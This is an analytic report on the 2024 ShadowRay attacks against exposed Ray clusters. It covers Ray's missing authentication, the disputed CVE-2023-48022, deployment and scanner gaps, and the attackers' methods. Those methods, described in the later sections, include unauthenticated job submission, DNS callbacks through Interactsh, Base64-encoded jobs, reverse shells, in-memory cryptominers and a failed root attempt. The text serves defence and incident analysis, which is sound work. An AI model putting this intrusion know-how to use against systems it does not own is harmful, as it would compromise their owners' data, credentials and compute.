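# The 2024 ShadowRay campaign against exposed Ray clusters

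## What is Ray, and how could a stranger run commands on a cluster?

On 26 March 2024 the Israeli firm Oligo Security reported in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* that attackers were running their own commands on internet-facing machines that organisations used for AI work. The machines ran Ray, an open-source framework that spreads a program over many computers. The attackers got in through a part of Ray that accepted work from anyone who could connect to it. Oligo called both the weakness and the attacks ShadowRay.

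### What Ray does

AI developers use Ray because many of their programs outgrow a single computer. A large model may not fit in one machine's memory, and even if it did, training it there would take too long. Splitting the work by hand means writing code that starts processes on each machine, passes data between them and recovers when one fails. With Ray, the programmer marks an ordinary Python function, and Ray's scheduler finds a machine with room for it, moves the data and handles failures. *Chrono::Ray* (2026), a paper on simulating mechanical systems, explains that the same program can move from a laptop to a cloud service without code changes.

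The company Anyscale maintains Ray and sells a hosted version of it. Ray was plainly in wide use when the weakness became public in November 2023. Dark Reading's coverage at the time, *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* (2023), listed OpenAI, Spotify, Uber, Netflix and Instacart among its users. The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) put downloads of Ray's ready-made software image at about five million, though that figure is a poor guide to the number of installations because automated systems download the same image repeatedly.

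A Ray cluster is a group of machines running Ray together. According to Ray's *Key Concepts*, it has one head node and any number of worker nodes. The head node can do the same work as the others, and it also runs the processes that manage the cluster. One of these is the autoscaler, which adds worker nodes when waiting tasks request more capacity than the cluster has, and removes idle ones. It responds to these requests regardless of who submitted the tasks, so on a cluster with this feature an intruder's work could in principle make the owner rent more machines.

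Such a cluster tends to hold several valuable things. Large models need GPUs, the expensive processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. A training program needs data, so the cluster can usually read the company's datasets, on its own disks or in cloud storage. It also loads or produces models, which are some companies' main asset. The program may fetch a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, or send queries to OpenAI. Both services use tokens, secret strings that let a program act as an account holder, and developers often leave tokens in settings that any program on the machine can read. This list comes from Oligo Security's general description of AI systems, and a given cluster may hold much less. A cluster can also hold cloud credentials. On Amazon's cloud, Ray's nodes by default get credentials with full rights over virtual machines and storage, and Bishop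 Fox extracted such credentials in a test.

### An ordinary job, from request to output

In Ray, a job is one application, made up of a script and all the tasks it starts. Ray's developers recommend submitting jobs through the Jobs API, an interface that accepts requests over HTTP, the protocol used for web pages. The Jobs API shares an address with the dashboard, the web interface where a team monitors its cluster. By default, both use port 8265 on the head node. Machines use numbered ports to separate different kinds of network traffic.

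To train a model on a Ray cluster, a researcher can submit a job request. According to Ray's overview of the Jobs API, the request consists of a command, typically one that starts a Python script, and a description of the files and software packages the script needs. The submission tool uploads the files, and Ray copies them to all the nodes, gives the job an identifier and starts the command. Ray's quickstart guide explains that the command runs on the head node unless the researcher specifies processors, GPUs or memory for it. The script then connects to the cluster and sends functions to other nodes, which run them and return the results.

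The script's output appears on the researcher's screen. The researcher can disconnect without stopping the job, which runs until it finishes or fails, and can return later to check its status, read its log or stop it. For jobs submitted through the Jobs API, Ray captures the main script's log, and Ray's users can read it in the dashboard. Unless the owner has arranged otherwise, the dashboard and its logs exist only while the cluster is running, according to Google Cloud's *Debug completed Ray jobs with Ray History Server*, so shutting down a cluster can also erase the history of what ran on it.

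### The same request from a stranger

None of these steps required a password. In the versions of Ray that Bishop Fox examined, 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the default configuration did not check who was sending a job. A stranger who could reach port 8265 could submit a command, receive a job identifier, wait for the command to run and then request the log. Bishop Fox demonstrated this with a harmless command that printed the machine's list of user accounts, and retrieved the output through the normal log function. The command did not have to be Python, since Ray accepts ordinary operating-system commands as jobs.

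In these break-ins, Ray worked as its developers had designed it, and the attackers did not have to exploit a programming error. According to the *Security* page of Ray's documentation, Ray makes no distinction between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection" (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and an S3 bucket is a unit of Amazon's cloud storage). Dark Reading quoted this wording in 2023, and it is still on the page. Berenice Flores Garcia, a consultant at Bishop Fox, told Dark Reading that an attacker needed only a connection to the right ports and some basic Python.

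The stranger could also run commands beyond the head node. Ray is designed to send functions to other machines, and a hostile script can use it to do this as easily as a training script can. Bishop Fox concluded that an intruder could get operating-system access to every node in the cluster, read the cluster's data and scripts, and delete other people's jobs. Its researchers also ran commands through Ray Client, a separate interface for interactive work that listens on port 10001. Bryce Bearchell, an independent researcher, reported another variant that used port 52365. Ray's configuration guide lists this as the default port of the dashboard agent, a helper process that runs on every node. Closing port 8265 while leaving the other ports reachable would therefore not have solved the problem.

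Ray's dashboard is closer to a control panel, but its name suggests a display, which may have made all this harder to see. AWS's *Ray Dashboard access and remote job submission*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud, warns that dashboard access is read and write access, including the ability to submit jobs.

### Authentication and authorization

Two checks could have blocked a stranger from running commands on a Ray cluster. Authentication establishes who is making a request, using a password, token or digital certificate. Authorization determines what that person may do, so that one colleague can read logs while another can also submit jobs. Ray had neither by default, so Bishop Fox was correct to class the ShadowRay flaw as missing authentication, and Oligo Security was also correct to describe a lack of authorization in the Jobs API.

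Ray's documentation did offer an optional mode called mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption behind secure websites, where normally only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. In mutual TLS the client has to present one too, which is a kind of authentication. Bishop Fox objected that Ray appeared to have no authorization model. An administrator who turned on mutual TLS could control who got in, but everyone admitted would have been able to run commands, because there was no way to give someone read-only access to the dashboard.

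Ray's current configuration guide describes TLS as a setting for gRPC, the protocol Ray's processes use to communicate with each other, while job submissions reach the dashboard over HTTP. If the same was true in 2023, mutual TLS may not have protected port 8265 at all, a problem Bishop Fox did not raise. Mutual TLS was also laborious to set up, because the operator had to generate certificates for the head node and the workers. It slowed performance and is off by default.

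Anyscale held that operators should secure the network around a cluster and not rely on checks within it. Ray added built-in token authentication only in version 2.52.0, long after the attacks Oligo reported. All users of a cluster share one secret, and Ray's developers still state that the framework has no access controls to separate one developer from another.

### Five CVEs and a swapped number

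Bishop Fox's researchers found the open interface and two other flaws on 22 August 2023. They wrote to Anyscale on 28 August, and Anyscale acknowledged the report the next day. Bishop Fox then waited its customary 90 days and published its advisory on 27 November.

Protect AI (2023), which runs the huntr programme to reward outside researchers for finding flaws in AI tools, also published findings on Ray in November. Near the end of Bishop Fox's waiting period, Protect AI disclosed that it had already told Anyscale about two of the three flaws. According to Bishop Fox, Dan McInerney had reported one of them to Protect AI on 24 August 2023, two days after Bishop Fox's discovery, and Harry Ha had reported the other in July 2022.

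Bearchell submitted two reports on the open Jobs API to huntr in the same period, and huntr closed both because Anyscale regarded the behaviour as intended. Protect AI did not list the missing authentication as a vulnerability, but it released a module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing break-ins, that ran commands by submitting jobs through the API. Oligo Security also credits Sierra Haex with disclosing some of the Ray flaws.

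The result was five entries in the CVE catalogue, the international list that gives each publicly reported software flaw a number. The scores run from 0 to 10. Vumetric's *Vulnerabilities > RAY Project* lists the scores and dates for the first three entries below. OSV's *CVE-2023-48023* (2023) and *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) give the scores for the last two.

| Entry | What a stranger could do | Score | Entry published | After Ray 2.8.1 |
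|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6019 | Run commands by hiding them in a dashboard web address | 9.8 | 16 November 2023 | Fixed |
| CVE-2023-6020 | Read any file on the server through a folder meant for web-page content | 7.5 | 16 November 2023 | Fixed |
| CVE-2023-6021 | Read any file on the server through the log-reading function | 7.5 | 16 November 2023 | Fixed |
| CVE-2023-48023 | Make the dashboard fetch a web address of the stranger's choosing | 9.1 | 28 November 2023 | Fixed |
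| CVE-2023-48022 | Run commands by submitting a job | 9.8 | 28 November 2023 | Not fixed; disputed |

Anyscale responded on 30 November in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), writing that it had fixed four of the five CVEs, two of them in Ray 2.8 before the entries appeared. Version 2.8.1 followed on 1 December. According to Bishop Fox, it fixed two of the three flaws in the firm's advisory, CVE-2023-6021 and CVE-2023-48023. The two earlier fixes were presumably for CVE-2023-6019 and CVE-2023-6020.

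The fixes for four of the five flaws gave limited protection to a cluster that strangers could reach, because even a prompt upgrade to 2.8.1 left the Jobs API open. Anyscale itself noted that anyone able to exploit the command-injection bug by sending a malformed web address could have asked the dashboard to run the same code. The file-reading flaws were similar, since a job can read files too.

The score of 9.8 for CVE-2023-48022 reflects how easily an attacker could take full control. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the official record, describes an attack over the network that has low complexity, requires no account and no action by any user, and has a high impact on the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score assumes that the attacker can reach the interface. Anyscale contests that assumption, so the record is tagged "disputed", which means that the catalogue's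 administrators have not decided who is right. The record lists versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, the two in Bishop Fox's advisory, but Bishop Fox stated that 2.8.1 had no authentication either.

Bishop Fox added to the confusion by accidentally swapping two CVE numbers in the first version of its advisory. It gave CVE-2023-48022 to the web-address flaw (server-side request forgery) and CVE-2023-48023 to the missing authentication, then corrected them on 4 December. SecurityWeek also corrected its article, *Critical Vulnerability Found in Ray AI Framework*, but Dark Reading's article of 28 November still has the numbers swapped.

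The reference databases still show traces of the swap. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the flaw correctly but puts it in the wrong category, server-side request forgery. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the same category to MITRE's record. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-48022* names the job submission API but attributes the flaw to insufficient input validation instead of missing authentication, and adds a stock explanation of request forgery. The swapped numbers probably caused all three errors. Because Ray 2.8.1 did fix the request forgery, a reader who relied on the uncorrected coverage could wrongly conclude that the upgrade had fixed CVE-2023-48022.

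## Why were clusters open to the internet without their owners knowing?

Ray's lack of authentication was dangerous only if strangers could reach the cluster, which operators were supposed to prevent, according to Ray's documentation. Many clusters were reachable anyway, and many vulnerability scanners gave no warning. Oligo Security blames both failures for the break-ins. Its evidence that owners did not know their clusters were exposed is plausible but limited. The industry experts it consulted had not heard of the CVE or of the Jobs API in the dashboard, but Oligo does not say how many it asked, and it published no survey of owners.

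### Which networks can reach a program

When a program such as Ray's dashboard starts, it binds to a network address, and that address determines which connections it can receive. Every computer has a loopback address, 127.0.0.1 (also called localhost), for connections to itself, and an address on each network it belongs to.

Suppose a researcher starts the dashboard on a rented cloud machine. If the dashboard binds to 127.0.0.1, only programs on that machine can connect to it. If the researcher binds it to 0.0.0.0, which stands for all of the machine's network interfaces, it accepts connections from every network the machine is on. If the machine also has a public address, anyone on the internet can reach the dashboard unless a firewall blocks port 8265.

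Port forwarding can also remove the protection of a loopback address. It passes connections from one port to another, often on a different machine, so an outsider who reaches the forwarding port also reaches the dashboard behind it.

### Did Ray's defaults expose the clusters?

Oligo wrote that Ray's dashboard "always binds" to all network interfaces. It added that many deployment templates on GitHub combined this with port forwarding, which could expose a machine to the internet by default. Some of these templates installed Ray versions from before the December 2023 fixes, so their users had the other flaws as well.

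Ray does not always make its dashboard reachable from other machines. Ray's *Cluster Management CLI*, the reference page for its start command, lists the dashboard's default address as 127.0.0.1, which is reachable only from the same machine. The standard command for starting a head node on a cloud machine, given in Ray's *Cluster YAML Configuration Options*, does not change that address. The reference page dates from April 2024, a few weeks after Oligo's report, so it may not reflect how earlier versions behaved.

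A thread on Ray's forum, *Cannot connect to cluster other than using loopback address on head node*, shows why people changed the setting. A user had built a cluster on Amazon's cloud from a Ray template but couldn't submit jobs from a laptop, because the dashboard accepted connections only from the head node itself. Someone apologised in reply that the example should have had "better defaults". They suggested either adding a dashboard address to the start command or deleting that part of the template, because the launcher's built-in default "should be right". The second suggestion makes sense only if the built-in default was more open than the documented one, so Oligo may have been right about some cloud clusters.

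Containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, made the open setting close to unavoidable. Each container normally has its own loopback address, so even the machine hosting the container can't reach a dashboard that binds only to that address. Docker users must therefore set the address themselves, according to Ray's dashboard page, which gives 0.0.0.0 as its example. Ray's sample configuration for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, also uses 0.0.0.0, but pairs it with a service type called ClusterIP, which only programs inside the Kubernetes cluster can reach. The same line lists two alternatives, NodePort and LoadBalancer, that can admit outside traffic.

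| How the user starts or opens the dashboard | Where it accepts connections | What else must happen before the internet can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Ray's start command with no extra settings | Its own machine only | The user changes the address or forwards the port, and the firewall allows it |
| Ray's documented command for cloud machines | Its own machine only | The same |
| Docker, following Ray's example | All of the container's interfaces | The user publishes the port on a public machine, and the firewall allows it |
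| Kubernetes, following Ray's sample configuration | All interfaces, behind an internal service | The user picks an external service type or forwards the port |
| Ray's port-forwarding command for Kubernetes | All interfaces of the machine where the user runs the command | That machine has a public address, and the firewall allows it |

Oligo also complained that Ray's official Kubernetes guide, and the KubeRay software that manages Ray on Kubernetes, encouraged people to expose the dashboard. The April 2024 documentation gave mixed advice. Ray's dashboard guide had a box headed "Danger" that told users not to expose the dashboard publicly without proper authentication. Further down, it gave the forwarding command in the last row of the table and told users to open the dashboard at the machine's own IP address. A note beneath said not to do this in production, but a researcher experimenting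 on a cloud machine with a loose firewall could follow the instructions and expose the Jobs API to the internet.

Other companies did the same. In a guide from Alibaba Cloud, users forward the port on all interfaces and then open the dashboard at 127.0.0.1, although forwarding it only on the loopback address would have been enough.

People also had a practical reason to open the port. Ray's Kubernetes quickstart describes submitting jobs through port 8265 without logging in to the head node, so teams that wanted to work remotely had to be able to reach that port. The documentation described safe ways to do this, such as an encrypted tunnel or a proxy that checks who is connecting, but they took more effort.

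Oligo was therefore right that common ways of deploying Ray left the dashboard with little protection from the internet, though it overstated how exposed the dashboard is by default. Oligo did not trace any compromised cluster to a particular template or guide, and it is unknown what share of the exposures each cause accounts for.

### Why scanners missed the flaw

Most companies use scanners instead of reading CVE entries one by one. These scanners list the packages in a project and look up each one in a vulnerability database. If the database has no active entry for a package, the scanner doesn't flag it.

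Oligo found that OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, did not contain CVE-2023-48022. Leitschuh (2025), in *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories*, an article for the security company Socket, traced the omission to the program that converts entries from the US government's database for OSV. The program treated every "disputed" entry as "withdrawn" to avoid false alarms. Andrew Pollock, who wrote it, also acknowledged confusing disputed entries with rejected ones.

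A disputed CVE entry remains in force, unlike a rejected one, which the CVE programme has withdrawn. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* reports that the 31,103 entries for 2023 included 603 rejected ones, most of them never published, and 126 that were still disputed when the firm counted.

Leitschuh raised the problem with OSV's maintainers in August 2025, and a one-line change restored more than 500 entries. OSV now lists the Ray flaw and marks it as disputed.

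GitHub's advisory database, which also supplies data to scanners, had a similar gap. The mechanism seems to have been different, though Leitschuh calls it the same issue. A copy of the advisory in CERT.dk's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) shows that GitHub published it in November 2023 without reviewing it or naming an affected package, so scanners could not match it to Ray. Leitschuh submitted a correction, and according to OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), GitHub reviewed the advisory on 30 September 2025, 22 months after publication.

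Even after attacks were confirmed, the Ray flaw was still missing in October 2025 from CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Leitschuh attributes this to CISA's rule that a listed flaw must have a clear remedy, since Anyscale had issued no patch. The security company VulnCheck has no such rule and added the flaw to its own list in August 2024.

Chainguard, which sells security-checked software packages, assessed the flaw inconsistently in two packages of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its *CGA-6v3r-ch3m-465f* marks one package "not affected" and repeats Anyscale's position as the reason. Its *CGA-49f8-3xr9-jgmp* marks the other "fix not planned" because Ray has no authentication.

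Oligo calls such a flaw a "shadow vulnerability", a CVE that static scans do not detect but that can still lead to a breach. Static scans examine code and package lists without running the software. Oligo argued that companies should monitor software while it runs, a kind of protection Oligo sells.

The missing entries probably mattered less than Oligo suggests. A package scanner with a perfect database would have flagged every copy of Ray, because no fixed version existed and the scanner cannot check whether outsiders can reach port 8265. Neil Carpenter, field chief technology officer at the cloud security firm Orca, said in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* that Orca reported the problem as a "posture risk", meaning an unsafe configuration, because an update could not fix it and the owner had to change a setting. A tool that checks network settings can give this warning whatever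 the CVE's status.

There had also been public warnings, including Bishop Fox's advisory and Dark Reading's coverage of it. But the "disputed" label removed an automatic warning that would have reached teams who did not follow security news.

### Is missing authentication a vulnerability?

On 30 November 2023, four months before Oligo's report, Anyscale argued that Ray's lack of authentication was neither a vulnerability nor a bug. It described Ray's core purpose as providing "arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service", so anyone the operator allows to contact the dashboard may run code by design. In its view, the security boundary between trusted and untrusted people lies outside the cluster, and operators have to maintain it by keeping untrusted machines away.

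Ray is meant to run submitted code, so Anyscale could not have solved the problem by stopping it from doing so. But that is no reason for Ray to accept code from anyone. SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a remote machine, also runs whatever its user types, but it normally requires a password or key first.

Ray's security page made "platform providers", the people who supply the computers, responsible for isolating clusters, and told developers to run only trusted code. An operator who read the page had fair warning. But in a small team one researcher may fill both roles, and Ray had no built-in check to catch a mistake.

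Anyscale's third argument was that authentication might do harm. The company had seriously considered adding it but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect to secure the network around the cluster. Ray's design partly supports this concern. Ray processes exchange Python objects using a tool called cloudpickle, and unpacking a malicious object can run code. A dashboard password would not have protected other ports that accept such objects, so users would still have needed a firewall. However, Anyscale gave no evidence that a password would have made users more careless, and the clusters in Oligo's report had neither a password nor a firewall.

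Oligo praised Anyscale's handling of the disclosures and did not deny that the documentation contained warnings. It replied that "AI experts are NOT security experts", so many would copy a template without understanding the risk. This makes the exposures foreseeable and is a good reason to change the product, but it does not refute Anyscale's point that operators were using Ray outside its stated conditions. Oligo also reported that Anyscale regarded authorization as "technical debt", a known shortcoming left for later, because adding it would be complex and might break existing programs. Anyscale did not mention this reason in its statement of 30 November.

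Carpenter, who accepted more of Anyscale's premise, told eSecurity Planet that if Ray was not going to authenticate its users, it could at least block access from outside the immediate subnet (the local section of a network) by default. This is a strong argument, because a product that depends on a network boundary can help enforce it. But Ray's documented default of 127.0.0.1 was already stricter than he asked for, so his criticism applies mainly to containers and templates that override it.

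Carpenter also told VentureBeat that the only security for some critical components was "a note on the last page of the documentation". That was an exaggeration by April 2024, because the dashboard guide contained a warning, but owners who didn't read the guide would have missed it.

In its original statement, Anyscale conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release as part of defence in depth, the practice of layering protections so that one failure does not expose the whole system. Anyscale did not change its definition of a vulnerability, but the concession weakened the practical case for going without authentication, because the exposed clusters were those whose outer layer of protection had failed.

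The CVE programme has since accepted Anyscale's reasoning in one case. Ray added token authentication but left it off by default, and VulnCheck registered that default as a new flaw in November 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) shows that the new entry was rejected in December, on the grounds that it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and conflicted with the 2023 entry, which still stands but is marked as disputed.

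### The same pattern in other AI software

Other AI frameworks also leave security to the surrounding network, as Ray does. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a honeypot for software that runs AI models, meaning a decoy system that records what attackers do. They argue that exposure is "a predictable consequence" of products that assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide it. The paper's closest parallel to Ray is Ollama, a popular program for running language models. By default, Ollama binds to loopback, so only programs on the same machine can reach it. Its documented setup for several users changes the address to 0.0.0.0, which makes it listen on every network interface.

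*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, a survey by Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), found 320,102 publicly reachable services from 15 AI tools in April 2025, using FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems. The number of separate machines was smaller, since 6,206 of the services shared one domain and two IP addresses. The researchers then sent harmless requests, without logging in, to samples from 13 of the tools. Of 384 Ollama services, 309 (about 80%) answered, compared with 14% for Jupyter Notebook, a tool for running code in a browser, and under 3% for vLLM. Only two of 381 services running Open WebUI, a chat interface, answered.

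Hammouchi and Lenzini summarise the survey as showing a widespread absence of authentication, which describes Ollama well but not all the tools. A low response rate does not prove good security, since some services may have exposed only a web page while the interface behind it was unreachable.

In their survey, Hou and colleagues blame the exposures on tools designed for a trusted local machine, container networking that opens those tools more widely than users realise, and authentication that is often off by default or poorly documented. The survey does not count exposed Ray clusters, however. It included 365 pages from Ray Serve, the part of Ray that makes models available to users, but searched for them on port 8000 instead of the dashboard's port 8265.

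The honeypot, which did not imitate Ray, recorded attackers using an intended function of LiteLLM, a gateway to many AI models, in much the same way. LiteLLM's feature for testing connections to outside tools can start a program specified in the request. Over eight weeks in 2026, three sources sent 601 requests that tried to use this feature to run code for stealing credentials. The honeypot ran on a single server, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. The first probes arrived within hours of the honeypot going online, although nobody had advertised it.

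## How did the attackers find and enter clusters, and how is this known?

The attackers entered through Ray's Jobs API, as an ordinary user would. The best evidence is Ray's record of the jobs they submitted, which Oligo Security read on compromised clusters and checked against several public sources. Oligo could see some steps in detail but learned little about how the attackers chose their targets or who they were.

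### What Oligo could see

Oligo probably read the job histories through the same unprotected dashboard the attackers had used to get in, since anyone who can open Ray's dashboard can read each job's command and log, but it did not describe its method. It also did not explain how it found the clusters it examined, so they may not be typical of exposed clusters.

A job history can be strong evidence that a command ran. If a stranger's job tries to print a file and the file's contents appear in the log, the command worked. Oligo reported several such cases, in which the attackers' jobs had printed the file where Linux stores password hashes (scrambled versions of users' passwords).

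The job history is much weaker evidence of what the attackers did next. A job that opens a reverse shell, a connection from the compromised machine that gives the attacker a command line on it, appears as a single entry. The attacker's commands and their results travel over that connection, so they don't normally reach the job's log. An attacker who finds a cloud password can also use it from another computer to copy data directly from the company's storage. Any trace of that would be in the cloud provider's logs.

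The job history also does not show who submitted a job, because Ray did not ask users to identify themselves. A clean history does not prove that a cluster was safe, because an intruder could delete other people's jobs, as Bishop Fox had found, and presumably their own.

Oligo's outside sources filled some of these gaps.

| Source | What Oligo learned from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
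| Internet-scan data, from services that regularly test which addresses accept connections | When a server linked to a miner began accepting connections | Whether the attackers were already using that server against Ray |
| Certificate records, which list the digital certificates issued for a domain | A domain in a suspicious job had existed since at least 2022; a further search linked it to a public testing service | Who was using the service |
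| A mining pool's website, where miners who combine their computing power can see their rankings | An account name from a miner's command appeared on the leaderboard | Who owned the account, and how much of its mining took place on Ray clusters |
| VirusTotal, which checks files and web addresses against many security products | It gave no warning about a download the attackers used | Whether the download was harmless |

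### The test job and the callback

An attacker needs a cluster's address to submit a job to it, but Oligo's 2024 report does not explain how the attackers got the addresses. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes ShadowRay, states that adversaries "can scan" public addresses for Ray dashboards, but nobody has published an observation of the 2024 attackers doing this.

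Oligo's later report, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), describes a campaign in which attackers sent a small test job to addresses across the internet and waited to see which machines responded. The report attributes that campaign to different people, but the 2024 attackers left a similar job behind and may well have worked the same way.

Oligo found the 2024 test job in the history of a compromised cluster. The job contained a short piece of Python code that made the machine look up a domain name. Computers routinely use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn such names into numerical addresses. The machine queries a nearby DNS server, which queries the server responsible for that domain. Here, that server belonged to Interactsh, a free, open-source tool for security testing. Interactsh gives each user a unique subdomain of one of its public domains and notifies them when any machine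 looks it up.

The lookup therefore served as a callback. When a request for their subdomain arrived, the attackers knew that a machine had accepted their job and run it. Oligo says they also learned the machine's IP address, but this may not always have been true, because a DNS query usually passes through a server run by the network or cloud provider, and Interactsh would then see that server's address. Attackers can avoid this problem by giving each target its own subdomain, so that the name in the request identifies the machine. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a 2026 report from a cloud security company, describes attackers matching callbacks to targets this way.

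Callbacks let the attackers send jobs in bulk and follow up only on the machines that responded. They could have fetched each job's log instead, as Bishop Fox did in its test, but they would have had to return to every address. A callback was also an early sign that the machine could reach the internet, which a miner or a reverse shell needs to do.

### Why encode the code and borrow a public service?

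The attackers had encoded their Python code in Base64, which represents any data with letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can decode Base64 without a key, as Oligo did, but it hid the domain name from people skimming the job list and from simple filters that search commands for suspicious words. Oligo concluded that the attackers were trying to avoid detection. This is likely, though programmers also use Base64 just to pass code through systems that would garble its punctuation.

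The encoding could not hide the lookup itself, so a company that monitored its DNS traffic could have seen a machine meant for training models contact a security-testing service. *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, a 2026 report from GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, recommends blocking such services' domains for this reason.

Interactsh's public servers are free, and the attackers could use them without registering a domain or renting a server that investigators might trace. The attackers' requests also mixed with those of legitimate testers. Oligo quotes a warning from Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, that attackers widely use Interactsh for testing and may follow up with real exploits.

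A callback is ambiguous evidence of an attack because security researchers may also trigger one. Between October 2025 and January 2026, GreyNoise recorded a campaign that tried to make honeypots imitating Ollama send callbacks. The campaign used 62 addresses in 27 countries and included 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. GreyNoise judged that those responsible were "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters" (people who look for flaws in return for rewards), although it thought the scale and timing pushed the limits of acceptable research.

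Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes similar requests from three addresses in spring 2026 and suggests they were probably hostile. Several sources on VirusTotal had flagged the addresses as malicious, and one address belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

The test job on the Ray cluster could also have come from a curious researcher, with someone else installing the miners. Oligo attributes both to the attackers but does not show that the same people submitted the test and a later job. Oligo's reading is still more likely, because attackers have since followed the same sequence on honeypots, which are decoy servers. On honeypots running software for AI agents, Wiz recorded commands that triggered a DNS callback. The attackers then fetched further code from a public text-sharing site, and the successful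 sessions ended with a cryptominer.

### Callbacks against AI servers in 2026

The technique is still in use, though it makes up a small share of the traffic reaching AI servers. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four honeypots that imitated Ollama from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network. Together they recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, and 79% of the requests were only for information about the server or its models.

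Thirty-one requests to download or upload a model had an outside web address in place of the model's name. All but three of these addresses matched the pattern of a callback domain. Elzer and colleagues link such domains to Interactsh and interpret the requests as a search for vulnerable targets. They caution that legitimate research scanners constantly contact internet-facing servers, so unrequested traffic is not necessarily malicious.

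Callbacks from Ollama servers show less than those from Ray clusters. A vulnerable Ollama server fetches the address it receives, which shows only that an outsider can make it send web requests. A Ray cluster that runs a test job has already executed the outsider's code, so the attacker can submit a second job without finding another flaw.

### Reverse shells and miners

Oligo found cryptominers or reverse shells on most of the clusters it identified and reported. It did not publish a complete timeline for any one cluster, so the order of the attackers' steps is partly inferred. But a test job makes most sense at the start, before the attackers knew which machines would run their commands.

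Firewalls often block incoming connections to a machine but allow outgoing ones, and a reverse shell takes advantage of this. The job the attacker submits makes the cluster connect to a server the attacker controls, and the attacker types commands into that connection. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), entry C0045 in its ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, adds that the attackers used Python's pty module, which makes such a connection behave like an ordinary terminal.

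A shell is more convenient than a series of jobs because the attacker can see the result of each command immediately and decide what to try next. Some of the shells were still active when Oligo examined the clusters.

Oligo describes the reverse shells as a way to gain persistence, but this is a loose use of the term. In MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, persistence means keeping access through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. A basic reverse shell ends when its process stops or the machine restarts. The attackers would have needed something to restart it, such as a scheduled task, and Oligo's 2024 report does not describe one. They may not have needed one, because they could submit another job and get a new shell as long as the Jobs API stayed open.

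Oligo found copies of the cryptocurrency miner XMRig running only in memory, so a search of the machine's disk could have missed them.

### Did the attackers need root?

Oligo examined a file that one of the reverse-shell jobs had fetched through a shortened web link. The file tried to gain the privileges of root, the Linux administrator account, which can read or change almost anything on a machine. It relied on sudo, a standard program that lets approved users run commands as root, so it could not work because sudo was not installed.

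MITRE's ATT&CK entry, by contrast, states that the attackers downloaded a payload "to gain root access" and does not mention the missing program. The wording is defensible as a description of the attackers' goal, but a reader could easily conclude that they succeeded.

Oligo found that many clusters were already running as root. The job histories support this, because the attackers' jobs had printed the file of password hashes, which Linux normally lets only root read. However, root inside a container does not automatically have full control of the host machine, and Oligo did not distinguish between root in a container and root on the host.

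The ATT&CK entry has other inaccuracies. It describes the attackers' Python code as "Base64-encrypted", although Base64 is an encoding, not encryption. It also lists the reverse shells under a technique for changing the settings files that run when a user opens a command line. That would be a form of persistence, but Oligo reported no such change.

These differences do not come from a second investigation. All ten techniques in the entry cite the same single reference, and the details closely follow Oligo's report. The ATLAS case also relies on what "the researchers" observed, and it repeats Oligo's overstated claim that Ray dashboards listen on all network interfaces by default. Both entries are useful summaries, but they do not corroborate Oligo's account.

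### One group or several?

Oligo named no suspects, but wrote that patterns across the compromised clusters pointed to "the same attackers". It added that they were "probably part of a well-established hacking group", citing the scale of the attacks and the chain of events. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), a MITRE summary published six months later, refers only to "unknown attackers".

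Payment accounts are probably the best way to test whether one group was responsible. A miner has to log in to its pool, so the command that starts it usually contains an account name. If miners on many clusters used the same account, the same people were probably collecting the money. Oligo traced one account on one pool, but it also found three kinds of miner and did not publish how many clusters paid into each account. One group could have run all three kinds, or three groups could have exploited the same weakness separately.

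Investigators could also look for signs of a single group, such as reverse shells on different clusters connecting to the same server, test jobs using the same Interactsh subdomain, or an unusual mistake repeated in the attackers' code. Signs of conflict between attackers would suggest more than one group. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found rival groups shutting down each other's miners on the same Ray clusters, so two intrusions on one cluster may be the work of different groups. Oligo's 2024 report mentions no such fighting, which is at best weak evidence for a single group.

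Shared tools are much weaker evidence that attacks are linked, because anyone can download XMRig or use Interactsh. In the campaign GreyNoise recorded, 99% of the attacks had the same technical fingerprint, but GreyNoise took this as a sign of shared automation, probably the widely available scanner Nuclei. The three addresses Zenity Labs reported sent requests in the same format, but Zenity still thought they might be "fragments of more than one campaign".

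Oligo's claim that the group was well established has even less support. Supporting it would require evidence linking the group to earlier crimes, such as a mining account, server or piece of malware that investigators had already tied to a known group, and Oligo offered none. Oligo also published the locations of the attackers' IP addresses, but these can show only where a server is, not who rented it.

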